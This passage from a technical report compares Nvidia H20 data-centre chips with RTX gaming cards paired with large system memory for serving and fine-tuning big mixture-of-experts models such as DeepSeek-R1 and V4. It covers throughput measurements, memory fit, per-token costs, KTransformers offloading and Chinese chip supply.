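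This calculation probably explains a claim that was common in the 2025 debate over banning the chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote that April that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference (running models). Somala's *Ban the H20* specifies that, at low batch sizes, the H20 produces 20 per cent more tokens per second at peak, with 25 per cent less delay between tokens. The low batch size matters a great deal, because a commercial service runs large batches.

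The number of users at which the H100 overtakes the H20 depends on the model. For R1's experts, the two chips are equally fast when each expert processes 44 tokens at once, which takes about 1,400 simultaneous conversations. For attention, the H100 pulls ahead with far fewer conversations, because all of R1's attention heads read the same compressed cache and the chip performs many operations on every byte of it. Liu calculates that, for 64 conversations of 8,192 tokens each, attention accounts for 9.4 of the 14.2 trillion operations in each decode step. DeepSeek's small cache saves memory but requires more arithmetic, which suits the H20 poorly because it has plenty of memory and little computing power.

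### What fits on a server, and how fast it runs for one user

A standard server holds eight accelerators. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, which is enough for R1 at 8 bits, while eight 80 GB H100s have only 640 GB, which is too little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 850 GB at 4.25 bits each. That is too large for eight of the original H20s, but it fits on eight of a later version with 141 GB each, also known as the H20-3e. Tencent recommends that version, or another GPU with a large memory, for serving its 295-billion-parameter model Hy3 on eight chips. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB, which would leave no room for a cache on two servers with 96 GB H20s, but would leave about 700 GB free on two servers with the 141 GB version.

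LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of V4-Pro on H20s by engineers from the SGLang project and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. With one user and a prompt of 256,000 tokens, a single server of 141 GB chips generated 271 tokens per second. At a million tokens of context it generated 183, and its memory had room for only one conversation. The highest speed cited for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, is 384 tokens per second, only 1.42 times the H20 server's 271. The B300 has about 46 times the arithmetic of the H20, in the number formats that each chip used, and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The small difference in speed suggests that arithmetic hardly matters for a single user, though the two measurements come from separate tests.

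Much of the H20's speed comes from speculative decoding, which predicts extra tokens for the main model to check. In the V4-Pro tests, a small module proposed up to seven tokens at a time, which raised the speed on two servers from 38 or 39 tokens per second to between 150 and 174. The checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. The gain depends on how often the main model accepts the proposals, so it will vary with the kind of text.

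An operator with less specialised software gets much less performance from the same chips. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a benchmark by the vendor haimaker, measured 38 tokens per second for one user of DeepSeek-V3.1 on an eight-chip server. That is still almost twice the 20 tokens per second that suit a person reading along.

### Ant Group's service for many users

Ant Group runs R1 on H20s for its own business, as *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The company uses separate servers for prefill and decode so that long prompts don't interrupt answers in progress, and each kind of server has a different layout.

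For prefill, one server of eight H20s splits every matrix across all its chips. This keeps the wait for the first token short, and the operator can add or remove servers one at a time as traffic changes. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each server processes 16,500 input tokens per second.

Decode uses two servers together. Their 16 chips divide the experts among themselves, but each chip handles attention for its own set of conversations. Liu calculates that this layout has enough memory for about 644 conversations of 8,192 tokens. Splitting the attention of every conversation across all 16 chips would lower the limit to about 70, because each chip would have to keep a full copy of DeepSeek's compressed cache. For a single user, however, the split layout has the higher ceiling, at 205 tokens per second compared with 85.

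Zhang and colleagues also tried spreading the experts over 32 chips instead of 16. With 32 conversations per chip, this lowered output from 675 to 585 tokens per second per chip. In a group of 16, about half of the traffic between experts stays on the fast links inside a server, but in a group of 32 only a quarter does. The rest crosses the network between servers, and Ant's H20 servers have half as much network bandwidth as the H800 servers in the same comparison.

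Ant sells three levels of service on this hardware:

| Level | First token within | Time per token under | Conversations per chip | Output tokens/s per server | Output tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 s | 70 ms | 48 | 5,712 | 15 |
| Pro | 1.5 s | 50 ms | 32 | 5,400 | 21 |
| Max | 1 s | 30 ms | 12 | 3,384 | 35 |

Ant runs two prefill servers for each instance of the model, so a complete unit seems to consist of four servers with 32 H20s in total. At the Pro level, it serves 512 conversations at once. If each request has 4,096 prompt tokens and 1,536 answer tokens, as in Ant's decode tests, the prefill servers can handle about eight requests per second and the decode servers about seven. The two are well matched only for requests with roughly this ratio of input to output.

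Because the H20 is short of arithmetic capacity, the Base level produces only 6 per cent more tokens than Pro despite having 50 per cent more conversations per chip. The same shortage limits the benefit of predicting extra tokens. A longer series of guesses raised output by 21 per cent when each chip had one conversation, but lowered it by 18 per cent when each had 32, because the chips then had no spare capacity for wrong guesses.

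### Does the H20 beat the H100 at decode?

For a large service, the published measurements point the other way. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports on DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. Zuo and colleagues cite the averages of DeepSeek's own service on H800s, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) covers a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Divided by the number of chips, the results are:

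| Chip | Prompt length | Input tokens/s per chip | Output tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Ant, Base level) | 4,096 | 2,060 | 714 |
| H800 (DeepSeek's service) | Mixed | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| GB200 | 2,000 | 26,156 | 13,386 |

The H100 produces almost four times as many output tokens as the H20, although the H100's memory is slower. Part of the difference comes from the test conditions. The H100 runs used shorter prompts and spread the model over more chips, and the speed for each user also differed. But these conditions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. The H20 is the better chip for decode with one user or a few, but probably not for a busy service running a model with DeepSeek's kind of attention.

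In prefill, the H100 processed only about three times as many input tokens per chip as the H20, although its peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. At 74 billion operations per token, excluding attention, the H20s used about 52 per cent of their peak arithmetic and the H100s about 24 per cent. A slower chip is easier to keep busy, so the ratio of peak speeds overstates the H20's practical disadvantage.

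The H20 is still useful for large services running newer models. In LMSYS's tests of V4-Pro on 16 of the 141 GB chips, each chip reached 760 output tokens per second while handling 32 conversations. That is slightly more than Ant got from R1 a year earlier with 32 conversations per chip, although V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters. The H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the engineers stored the experts at 4 bits and calculated at 8. The 4-bit storage and a more compact cache format together gave each chip in the 32-chip layout room for almost four times as many tokens of conversation. The engineers checked accuracy only lightly, on 1,000 school-level maths problems. The model solved 95.5 per cent of them, just above the engineers' threshold of 95.

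The price of the chip gives a rough cost per token. IFP reports Chinese orders of 1.3 million H20s for 16 billion dollars, or about 12,300 dollars each. Over four years of continuous use, that comes to 35 cents an hour. If the rest of the server, the network and electricity double this, Ant's unit of 32 chips costs about 22 dollars an hour. At the Pro level it generates 39 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about 60 cents, including prompt processing. Real costs will be higher, because no service runs at full load around the clock. Still, this is cheap enough for a commercial service if the operator has enough users and Ant's engineering skill. The haimaker benchmark got only 865 tokens per second from a whole server with 64 users, who waited 1.7 seconds on average for the first token.

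### Long prompts and agents

The H20 can process very long prompts if enough chips work on them together. In LMSYS's tests of V4-Pro, the engineers divided the model's layers among several servers, which worked on successive pieces of the prompt at the same time:

| Prompt length | Wait on 16 H20s | Wait on 32 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.0 s | 5.9 s |
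| 1 million tokens | 79 s | 44 s |

Short prompts gain nothing from the extra servers because they have too few pieces to keep all the servers busy. The engineers also split every expert across the eight chips of a server instead of placing whole experts on single chips. This causes more traffic, which the H20's fast links can carry, but it prevents a chip with popular experts from delaying the others.

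A wait of 44 seconds may be acceptable for a prompt as long as several books, but tying up 32 chips for that long is harder to accept. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, uses measurements of an internal trillion-parameter model to estimate the throughput of a cluster with 96 H20s. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and answers 1,024. In the best arrangement, 72 chips would work on prefill and 24 on decode. The cluster would complete 2.11 requests per second, or 23 output tokens per second per chip. Ant's unit produces about 340 per chip at the Pro level, counting its prefill chips. The models and speed targets differ, but the length of the prompts probably explains most of the gap.

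Replacing 32 of the H20s with H200s, which have the H100's full arithmetic speed, raised estimated throughput by 54 per cent, to 3.24 requests per second. The minimum wait for the first token among the slowest tenth of requests fell from 9.7 seconds to 3.5. The H200s handled only prompts above about 19,000 tokens and sent the resulting cache to the H20s over an ordinary network. For the same money, the gain in throughput was only about 15 per cent, which implies that the researchers priced an H200 at about two H20s. The H20 is therefore usable even for this work, though inferior to the H200.

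Agents produce long prompts of this kind because they work through a task in many steps and read files and results along the way. But each step's prompt mostly repeats the previous one, so a service that keeps the KV cache has to process only the new part. In DeepSeek's own service, 56 per cent of input tokens were already in the cache, according to Zuo and colleagues. An H20 operator therefore depends heavily on good caching, and agents that keep reading new material still require a lot of computation.

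### Hunyuan-Large and fine-tuning on H20s

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open MoE model from November 2024, is the best-known example of training on H20s, but the evidence is more limited than its fame suggests. The model has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (*Hunyuan-Large*, 2024). *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports, citing the project's README file, that Tencent trained the model on H20s. It concludes that better software can overcome export limits based on hardware thresholds.

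A copy of the README from that month, kept by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, does not support this reading. In it, Tencent says it used H20s to test fine-tuning and to measure the finished model's speed, but does not name the chips used for pretraining, the long first run that creates a model. Unless Tencent changed the file in the first days after release, Gupta and colleagues seem to have mistaken a statement about fine-tuning for one about pretraining. They also examined the training code and found that it was written for Nvidia data-centre chips of the A100 generation or later. They acknowledge that the code cannot narrow the choice further, so the chips could have been A100s or H100s. IFP is more cautious in its detailed discussion and writes that Tencent "may have used" H20s.

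The README is good evidence for fine-tuning, though. Tencent gives a minimum of 32 H20s for full-parameter fine-tuning and eight for LoRA, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Both setups require moving part of the data to the servers' ordinary memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning needs 6.2 TB, twice what 32 H20s hold. For LoRA, the frozen weights alone take up 778 GB in BF16, just over the 768 GB on one server's eight H20s.

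With LoRA on eight chips, each training step took about 35 seconds. If every chip processes one full-length text per step, that is 470 tokens per second, or about six hours for 10 million tokens. A company can therefore adapt a model of this size overnight on one server. Training at this rate uses around a tenth of the H20s' arithmetic capacity, so transfers to and from ordinary memory were probably the bottleneck, and a faster chip with the same memory might not help much.

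Full-parameter fine-tuning of R1 is a much larger job. Tencent Cloud's *Resource Guide for Large Model Training* recommends 256 GPUs for it, compared with 64 for Hunyuan-Large. The guide names a type of machine but not the chip inside, so it doesn't show that anyone has done this on H20s. At 96 GB each, 256 H20s would have 24.6 TB of memory, more than twice the 10.7 TB that the job needs.

Reinforcement learning should suit the H20 better than other kinds of training, because generating the model's attempts is decode work. Tencent's instructions for Hunyuan-Large don't cover reinforcement learning, but existing measurements allow an estimate. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours in total on 512 H800s. In the services compared above, an H800 generated 2.6 times as many tokens as an H20, and its peak arithmetic throughput is 6.7 times as high. The same runs would therefore take 30 to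 77 days on 512 H20s, or four to ten days on 4,096 if the work divides evenly. A large Chinese technology company could easily afford several thousand H20s, but most others could not.

The H20's shortage of arithmetic has its full effect in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million H800-hours to train. If an H20 takes 6.7 times as long as an H800 to do the same work, 10,000 H20s would need about 78 days, the same as 1,500 H800s. This estimate is too high if H20s use a larger share of their peak arithmetic than H800s in training, as they do in prefill. A large company could pretrain a model on H20s, but it would need several times as many chips, servers and network connections as with H800s.

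### How many H20s China has

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China, according to Somala. IFP also put the number in China at roughly a million in April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had another 1.3 million on order at that time, which would have more than doubled the stock, but the US imposed its licence requirement within days. It is unclear how many of the ordered chips Nvidia delivered before or after that.

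A million H20s can do as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million. Arranged in units like Ant's, they could serve 16 million conversations with R1 at once, each at 21 tokens per second.

In August 2026, LMSYS described H20s as still "widely deployed" and available at scale. This is evidence only about the chips that Chinese companies already have. New deliveries need approval from Washington and at least tolerance from Beijing. A company that already owns thousands of H20s can keep using them for new open models, as Ant has done with V4-Pro, but it cannot count on buying more.

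## Gaming cards with system memory: a 671-billion-parameter model on one to four RTX 4090s

Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up at least 336 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. But a server can hold a terabyte or more of ordinary system memory, and KTransformers, free software from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, uses it alongside the card's own memory. The graphics card handles the parts of the model used for every token, and the server's main processor (the CPU) handles the experts. KTransformers also works inside SGLang, the serving system used in the H20 tests, as LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes.

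### How KTransformers divides the work

*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts 17 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters on the card and the other 654 billion in ordinary memory. R1 has the same structure. The 17 billion include attention, the routers and the shared experts, which every token uses. The 654 billion are the routed experts. Each token uses eight of the 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, or 20.4 billion parameters in total. The slower memory therefore holds 97 per cent of the model but only about 55 per cent of the parameters used for each token.

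In each of these layers, the card first computes attention, reading the KV cache from its own memory. The router, which also runs on the card, picks eight experts. The card then sends the CPU the token's current vector, which is 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB at 16 bits each. The CPU reads the eight experts from system memory and computes their outputs while the card computes the shared expert's. The CPU sends its result back, the card adds it to the shared expert's output, and the next layer begins.

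Over the whole model, less than 2 MB crosses the connection between card and CPU for each token. Some older programs also kept the experts in ordinary memory, but copied the chosen ones to the card to compute them. At 4 bits, that means moving about 12 GB per token. The connection, PCIe 4.0, carries at most 32 GB per second, so such a program cannot reach three tokens per second unless the card already holds some of the experts. A server with two Intel processors can read its own memory at 440 GB per second, so it is much better to compute the experts on the CPU.

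None of this would help much with a dense model. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B would reach only about two tokens per second on such a server.

The two processors mostly take turns, so their times add up:

time per token ≥ expert bytes ÷ system memory bandwidth + other bytes ÷ graphics memory bandwidth

Programs that divide the work this way can easily waste much of that bandwidth. Fiddler, an earlier program, started more than 7,000 separate small jobs on the card for every token. Each start took 16 microseconds, which added up to more than a tenth of a second per token. KTransformers bundles these jobs into one. It also splits every expert between the two CPUs, so that each CPU reads only its own memory, at 220 GB per second, rather than the other CPU's, at 125 GB per second. Chen and colleagues measured gains of up to 23 per cent from bundling and up to 63 per cent from the split.

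Their last improvement, "expert deferral", changes the model slightly. Normally the CPU sits idle while the card computes attention. With deferral, the CPU uses that time to finish the less important experts, and their output enters the model one layer late. This made V3 a third faster at 16 bits. At 4 bits, deferring six of the eight experts lowered its average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent when the same six were left out altogether.

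### The result of February 2025

Three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the KTransformers developers ran it on a single 24 GB RTX 4090 D, the Chinese version, with 382 GB of system memory. The machine processed up to 286 prompt tokens per second and generated up to 14. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers*, the project's documentation, reports a speed-up of 3 to 28 times.

Both top speeds came from a version that used six experts per token instead of eight. This probably did little harm to the model's answers, since V3's LiveBench average changed by only 0.1 per cent when Chen and colleagues later dropped its two lowest-scoring experts.

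The 4-bit format in the test takes about 0.6 bytes per parameter, because it stores some matrices at 6 bits, so six experts per layer come to 9.2 GB per token. If the machine's two Intel processors read memory at 440 GB per second, like the similar pair that Chen and colleagues measured, reading those experts takes 21 milliseconds. The card needs another 10 milliseconds to read its own 10 GB. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of about 32 tokens per second, and the software reached a little under half of that.

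Fourteen tokens per second was usable, though slower than the 20 that suit a person reading along. Prefill was the bigger weakness, because a 32,000-token prompt takes almost two minutes at 286 tokens per second.

### Speeds in 2026

*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua and the company Xingyun Integrated Circuits, contains the most thorough test of a large model on this kind of machine. The computer had two AMD server processors, two RTX 5090s and 24 memory modules with a total of 1.15 TB and a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second. It generated 21.5 tokens per second with R1 at its original 8 bits and all eight experts. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 38 tokens per second.

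*FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is designed for cheaper machines. It serves DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, on one RTX 5090. The researchers tested it on a rented server but limited the CPU to roughly desktop speed.

| Software | Model | Graphics card | Output tokens/s, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTransformers, February 2025 | R1, 4-bit, six experts | RTX 4090 D | 14 |
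| KTransformers, tested by Wang and colleagues | R1, 4-bit | RTX 5090s | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1, 4-bit | RTX 5090s | 28 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1, 8-bit | RTX 5090s | 21.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi K2, 8-bit | RTX 5090s | 22.4 |
| FreeToken | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4-bit | RTX 5090 | 22–25 |
| FreeToken | GLM-5.2, 4-bit experts | RTX PRO 6000 | 14.9 |

GLM-5.2 is much newer than R1 and a little larger, with 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, and the computer had another 512 GB of system memory. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, reached 7.3 tokens per second on the same machine.

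An ordinary desktop has only two memory channels, which deliver 80 to 90 GB per second at best. Reading all of V4-Flash's active parameters from system memory would limit generation to about a dozen tokens per second. FreeToken roughly doubles this by keeping recently used experts on the card, since a model often picks some of the same experts for consecutive tokens. The card has room for only 11 per cent of V4-Flash's experts, but 61 per cent of expert reads during generation are for experts already on the card. In the same space, the figure would be 41 per cent for KTransformers, which chooses the card's experts during prefill, and 11 per cent for llama.cpp.

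When an expert is missing, the computer can either copy it to the card or use the CPU. FreeToken divides the work by measured speed:

experts copied to the card = missing experts × connection speed ÷ CPU's expert-reading speed

On a desktop with a fast PCIe 5.0 connection, the formula sends nine in ten of the missing experts to the card. On a laptop with a slow connection, it sends one in four and leaves the rest to the CPU.

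### Long prompts

Prefill needs to split the work differently between the CPU and GPU, because a long prompt uses nearly every expert in every layer and the CPU can't do that much arithmetic quickly enough. Chen and colleagues reached 21 trillion operations per second on one Intel processor with special matrix instructions, four times as many as with standard software. An RTX 5090 can do up to 419 trillion per second at 8 bits.

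Wang and colleagues therefore send the experts to the card during prefill, transferring the next group while the card computes with the current one. They have to transfer every expert once, however short the prompt. For R1 at 8 bits that is 654 GB, which takes about 12 seconds at the 53 GB per second that Yang and colleagues measured over PCIe 5.0. With a long prompt, the transfer time is spread over many tokens. One RTX 5090 reached 1,200 tokens per second and processed 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds, while two reached 1,800 tokens per second. For prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues run the experts on the CPU.

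The RTX 4090 is at a disadvantage here because it has the older PCIe 4.0 connection, which delivered 25 GB per second in the FreeToken tests. At that rate, moving R1's experts takes 26 seconds at 8 bits and about 16 at 4 bits.

Agents make the problem worse because they often delete older parts of the text, and the software may then have to process thousands of tokens again. When Yang and colleagues ran coding and email agents on an RTX 5090, the longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds with FreeToken, 232 seconds with llama.cpp and 946 seconds with KTransformers. OpenClaw, the program behind the email agent, normally gives up after 120 seconds, so a longer wait makes the agent fail. FreeToken avoids most of the repeated work by saving the model's state at the points where agent programs usually cut the text, such as the start of a tool call. FreeToken's developers made these measurements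 themselves, but they are consistent with the slow prefill of CPU-based systems.

### Adding users and adding cards

The main weakness of this approach is serving several users at once. Batching helps little because six people using R1 on one computer mostly need different experts. If the router picks experts evenly, their six tokens use 44 different experts per layer on average, compared with 48 if there were no overlap, so the CPU has to read almost six times as much as for one user.

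Wang and colleagues found a way to help two users. The card computes attention for one while the CPU computes experts for the other, so neither processor waits as long. After that the gains nearly stop:

| Simultaneous users | Total output tokens/s | Output tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 33.6 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 34 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 35 | 5.8 |

A new user's long prompt can also interrupt other users' answers. With two cards, one can process the prompt while the other keeps generating answers. In these tests, this slowed a single running answer by less than 15 per cent.

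More cards add memory for experts, but most software gains little from them. In *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that existing systems don't speed up properly as cards are added. Their own software has 1.9 to 15.5 times the throughput of earlier systems on models of 284 to 753 billion parameters, but they tested it on workstation and data-centre cards, not the RTX 4090. KVCache-AI reports that a much bigger machine, with eight 48 GB L20 data-centre cards, served eight conversations with R1 at a total of 88 output tokens per second, or 11 each.

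Support for the RTX 4090 also lags behind support for newer cards. According to KVCache-AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, KTransformers should run that model on the 4090, but the developers have tested their instructions only on the 5090. In *Seeking Help*, a thread on the forum for the serving software vLLM, a user couldn't start the model on eight RTX 4090s with 48 GB each. The user was told that vLLM did not officially support the card for V4-Flash and was pointed to an unofficial version. Volunteers usually add the missing support eventually, but a buyer of old cards may have to wait for each new model.

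### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

The loss depends on the model and on which parts the software quantizes. Splitting the model between card and CPU helps because the card can keep attention at higher precision. The routed experts take up nearly all of the memory, and they tolerated 4 bits well in the tests of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next described earlier.

KVCache-AI warns that its fastest 4-bit format can cause a "huge accuracy drop" in some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small MoE model. Good measurements for R1 itself are scarce. Chen and colleagues tested V3 at 4 bits and reported scores such as 94.8 per cent on school-level maths problems, but they compared it only with other 4-bit versions. The loss for R1 is probably small, though important uses warrant a direct test.

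An owner with enough memory can also avoid the question by running the model at 8 bits. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 this way, the models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points below the published results on two knowledge tests. The researchers attribute the difference to settings.

The problem has largely gone away for many newer models, because their developers now publish 4-bit weights themselves. A home user of these models, which include V4-Flash, Kimi K3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, runs the same expert weights as a data centre. KVCache-AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking Native* lists a minimum of 650 GB of system memory and a 48 GB card for Kimi-K2-Thinking, so a standard RTX 4090 does not have enough memory.

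### Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3

In November 2025 the KTransformers developers added fine-tuning by connecting their software to LLaMA-Factory, an open toolkit that manages the data and settings of a training run. They used LoRA to train the 671-billion-parameter V3. R1 needs the same amount of memory.

The division of work stays the same. The card holds the attention layers and the small LoRA matrices added to them, while the CPU computes the frozen experts. After each piece of text, the CPU must also pass gradients back through the experts so that they reach the layers below. With several cards, each holds some of the layers, so none needs a full copy.

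KVCache-AI reports 1.2 to 1.3 TB of system memory for V3, which matches the size of one 16-bit copy of the experts (654 billion parameters at two bytes each take 1,308 GB). But the developers also describe storing a transposed copy of each expert for the backward pass, which would double the memory needed at 16 bits. The experts may have been stored at 8 bits, which the software also supports, since two 8-bit copies would take 1.3 TB.

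Fine-tuning realistically needs four standard 24 GB RTX 4090s, although the developers advertise it on two to four. Their test machine had two 48 GB cards, a modified version that Nvidia does not sell, and they measured 70 GB of graphics memory use. Two standard cards have only 48 GB in total, and three have 72 GB, which leaves almost nothing spare. Four should work, but the published test does not cover that set-up.

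Each training step processed 16 texts of 512 tokens, or 8,192 tokens, in 203 seconds, which matches the developers' stated speed of 40.35 tokens per second. They also give 55.8 trillion operations per step for the experts, but that covers only one of the 16 texts, and the full step takes 893 trillion. At the 18 trillion operations per second they measured on the CPU, this accounts for 50 of the 203 seconds. The rest presumably goes to attention, moving data and waiting, so there was a good deal left to improve.

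The reported speeds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model that the developers trained for comparison, are also inconsistent. One table lists KTransformers at 530 tokens per second, 75 per cent faster than Hugging Face's standard software, but another lists it at 228, which would make it slower. Its speed advantage on small models is therefore doubtful. Both tables list the same speed for V3, which neither of the other two programs in the comparison could train.

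#### What the training achieved

The developers trained the models on three tasks. For one, chatting in the persona of a cat girl, they show sample answers but no scores. They give results from before and after training for the other two. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer.

| Task | V3 before | V3 after | V2-Lite before | V2-Lite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
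| Exaggerated "translated" style, ROUGE-L | 10.1 | 34.5 | 19.2 | 33.1 |
| Medical short answers, ROUGE-L | 10.1 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 28.4 |
| Medical multiple choice, % correct | 58.3 | 79.3 | 6.5 | 48.1 |

Training clearly worked, but the models learned less about medicine than the table suggests. V2-Lite's 6.5 per cent before training is far below what random guessing would score on questions with four or five options, so it must often have failed to answer in the expected form. Some of V3's gain may also come from learning the answer format.

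After training, V2-Lite imitated the style almost as well as V3, so a buyer who only wants a certain tone can do without the terabyte of memory. V3 still scored 31 points higher on the medical questions. KVCache-AI presents these results only as evidence that the method works. Most tests used a single dataset with at most 20,000 examples, and the developers did not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary.

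#### How long a job takes

The job used as an example for other hardware has 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At 40 tokens per second, one pass through these 10 million tokens takes 69 hours, or almost three days. Three passes, the number in the developers' sample settings, take nearly nine days. The developers' promise of results "within hours" holds for smaller jobs, such as 1,000 examples of 512 tokens, which take three and a half hours per pass.

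The software has improved since. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1*, from April 2026, announces a rebuilt version that needs about half as much ordinary memory. If the saving applies fully to V3, 650 GB would be enough. The new version also trains 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, an older method of moving training data to ordinary memory, but this ratio can't be compared directly with the earlier 40 tokens per second. KVCache-AI's *KT-FT Fine-Tuning and Inference Loop* (2026) explains how to convert the LoRA matrices from a Qwen3.5 training run and serve them with SGLang, so the method is no longer limited to DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025.

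KTransformers can also run direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers that the user has to supply. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's would take too long, because the model must write its own attempts. At around 35 tokens per second, it would take centuries to write as much as 512 H800s could in R1's training runs.

### Smaller models and large-memory desktops

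Most people who want a private model do not need a server with a terabyte of memory. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it takes about 18 GB, so it fits on one RTX 4090 with some room for the cache. It runs fast even when it does not fit in graphics memory. In the FreeToken tests, an RTX 4060 laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory generated 39 tokens per second with a 4-bit version. An RTX 4090 generated about 43 with the 16-bit version, which is nearly three times the size of the card's memory.

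V4-Flash, the next step up, has experts that take 140 GB at 4 bits. KVCache-AI recommends at least 256 GB of system memory, which a good desktop board can hold. The CPU no longer has to be a server model, because KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.2* added support for consumer processors without the special instructions that earlier versions relied on, at least for some 4-bit formats.

Another option is a small desktop computer whose CPU and graphics processor share one large memory, so data doesn't have to cross a slow connection between them. Nvidia's GB10 machines each have 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 270 GB per second, three times that of an ordinary desktop. One machine has too little memory for V4-Flash in its original format, but two linked together can run it. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user with two linked machines reports room for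 820,000 tokens of cache, enough for four conversations of 200,000 tokens each. With both machines reading from memory at once, the maximum speed is close to 80 tokens per second, before any losses on the link.

AMD's competing chip, Strix Halo, also comes with up to 128 GB of memory. The blog post *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* describes running the model on a single machine with a modified version of llama.cpp. This requires compressing the weights further, since the experts alone exceed 128 GB at 4 bits. The same model failed completely on four old Nvidia P40 cards, although these nominally have more arithmetic power.

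### The price of the machine and the four tests

Memory now makes up a large part of the cost. Wang and colleagues put DDR5 at about 3 dollars per GB, but that was before most of the surge in memory prices. For late 2026, 10 to 20 dollars is probably a more realistic range for server modules. The following estimates allow 15,000 dollars for the processors, graphics cards and everything else:

| Price per GB | Serving machine with 1,152 GB | Fine-tuning machine with 1,536 GB |
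|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | 18,500 dollars | 19,600 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 26,500 dollars | 30,400 dollars |
| 20 dollars | 38,000 dollars | 45,700 dollars |

These machines do very well on the first test, whether the model fits. R1 fits at 8 bits with 400 GB to spare. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.5 TB, so it does not fit in 1,152 GB, but it would if the same 24 slots held modules of twice the capacity. That much memory alone would cost 23,000 dollars at 10 dollars per GB.

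For one user, R1 and V4-Flash just reach 20 tokens per second, a comfortable speed for reading. GLM-5.2 falls short, and K3.1 Pro would too, generating 11 to 14 tokens per second if it used memory as efficiently as R1 did for Wang and colleagues. At that speed, a user would wait at least 12 minutes for a reasoning model to draft 10,000 tokens before answering.

The machines fail the third test, cheap service for many users. Over four years of constant use, the serving machine costs roughly 0.90 to 1.20 dollars an hour including electricity, at memory prices of 10 to 20 dollars. A million tokens of R1 then cost 11 to 16 dollars with one user and 7 to 10 with two, compared with about 60 cents on Ant Group's H20s. Someone who uses the machine for two hours a day pays well over 100 dollars per million tokens. The machine makes sense for buyers who must keep their data in the building, or who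 want to study or alter the model itself.

These machines can fine-tune R1 with LoRA but not with full-parameter training, which needs 10.7 TB of memory. The three-day job above costs $70 to $100 in machine time, which a small company or a university group can afford. The slow pace is a bigger problem, because adapting a model usually takes several attempts, and each one occupies the machine for days.

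## Gaming and workstation cards in Chinese data centres

Chinese technology companies bought gaming and workstation cards for their data centres on a large scale in 2026, and ordered many more than Nvidia could make. A company that can afford enough cards can keep a whole model in graphics memory. A computer with two RTX 5090s and a terabyte of system memory keeps the model's experts in slower system memory, so it works well for one user but poorly for six.

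### Orders and deliveries

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards. According to a summary of the report in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, Chinese production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still fell short of what the largest companies wanted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips is now effectively zero. That figure probably excludes gaming and workstation cards, even those installed in data centres.

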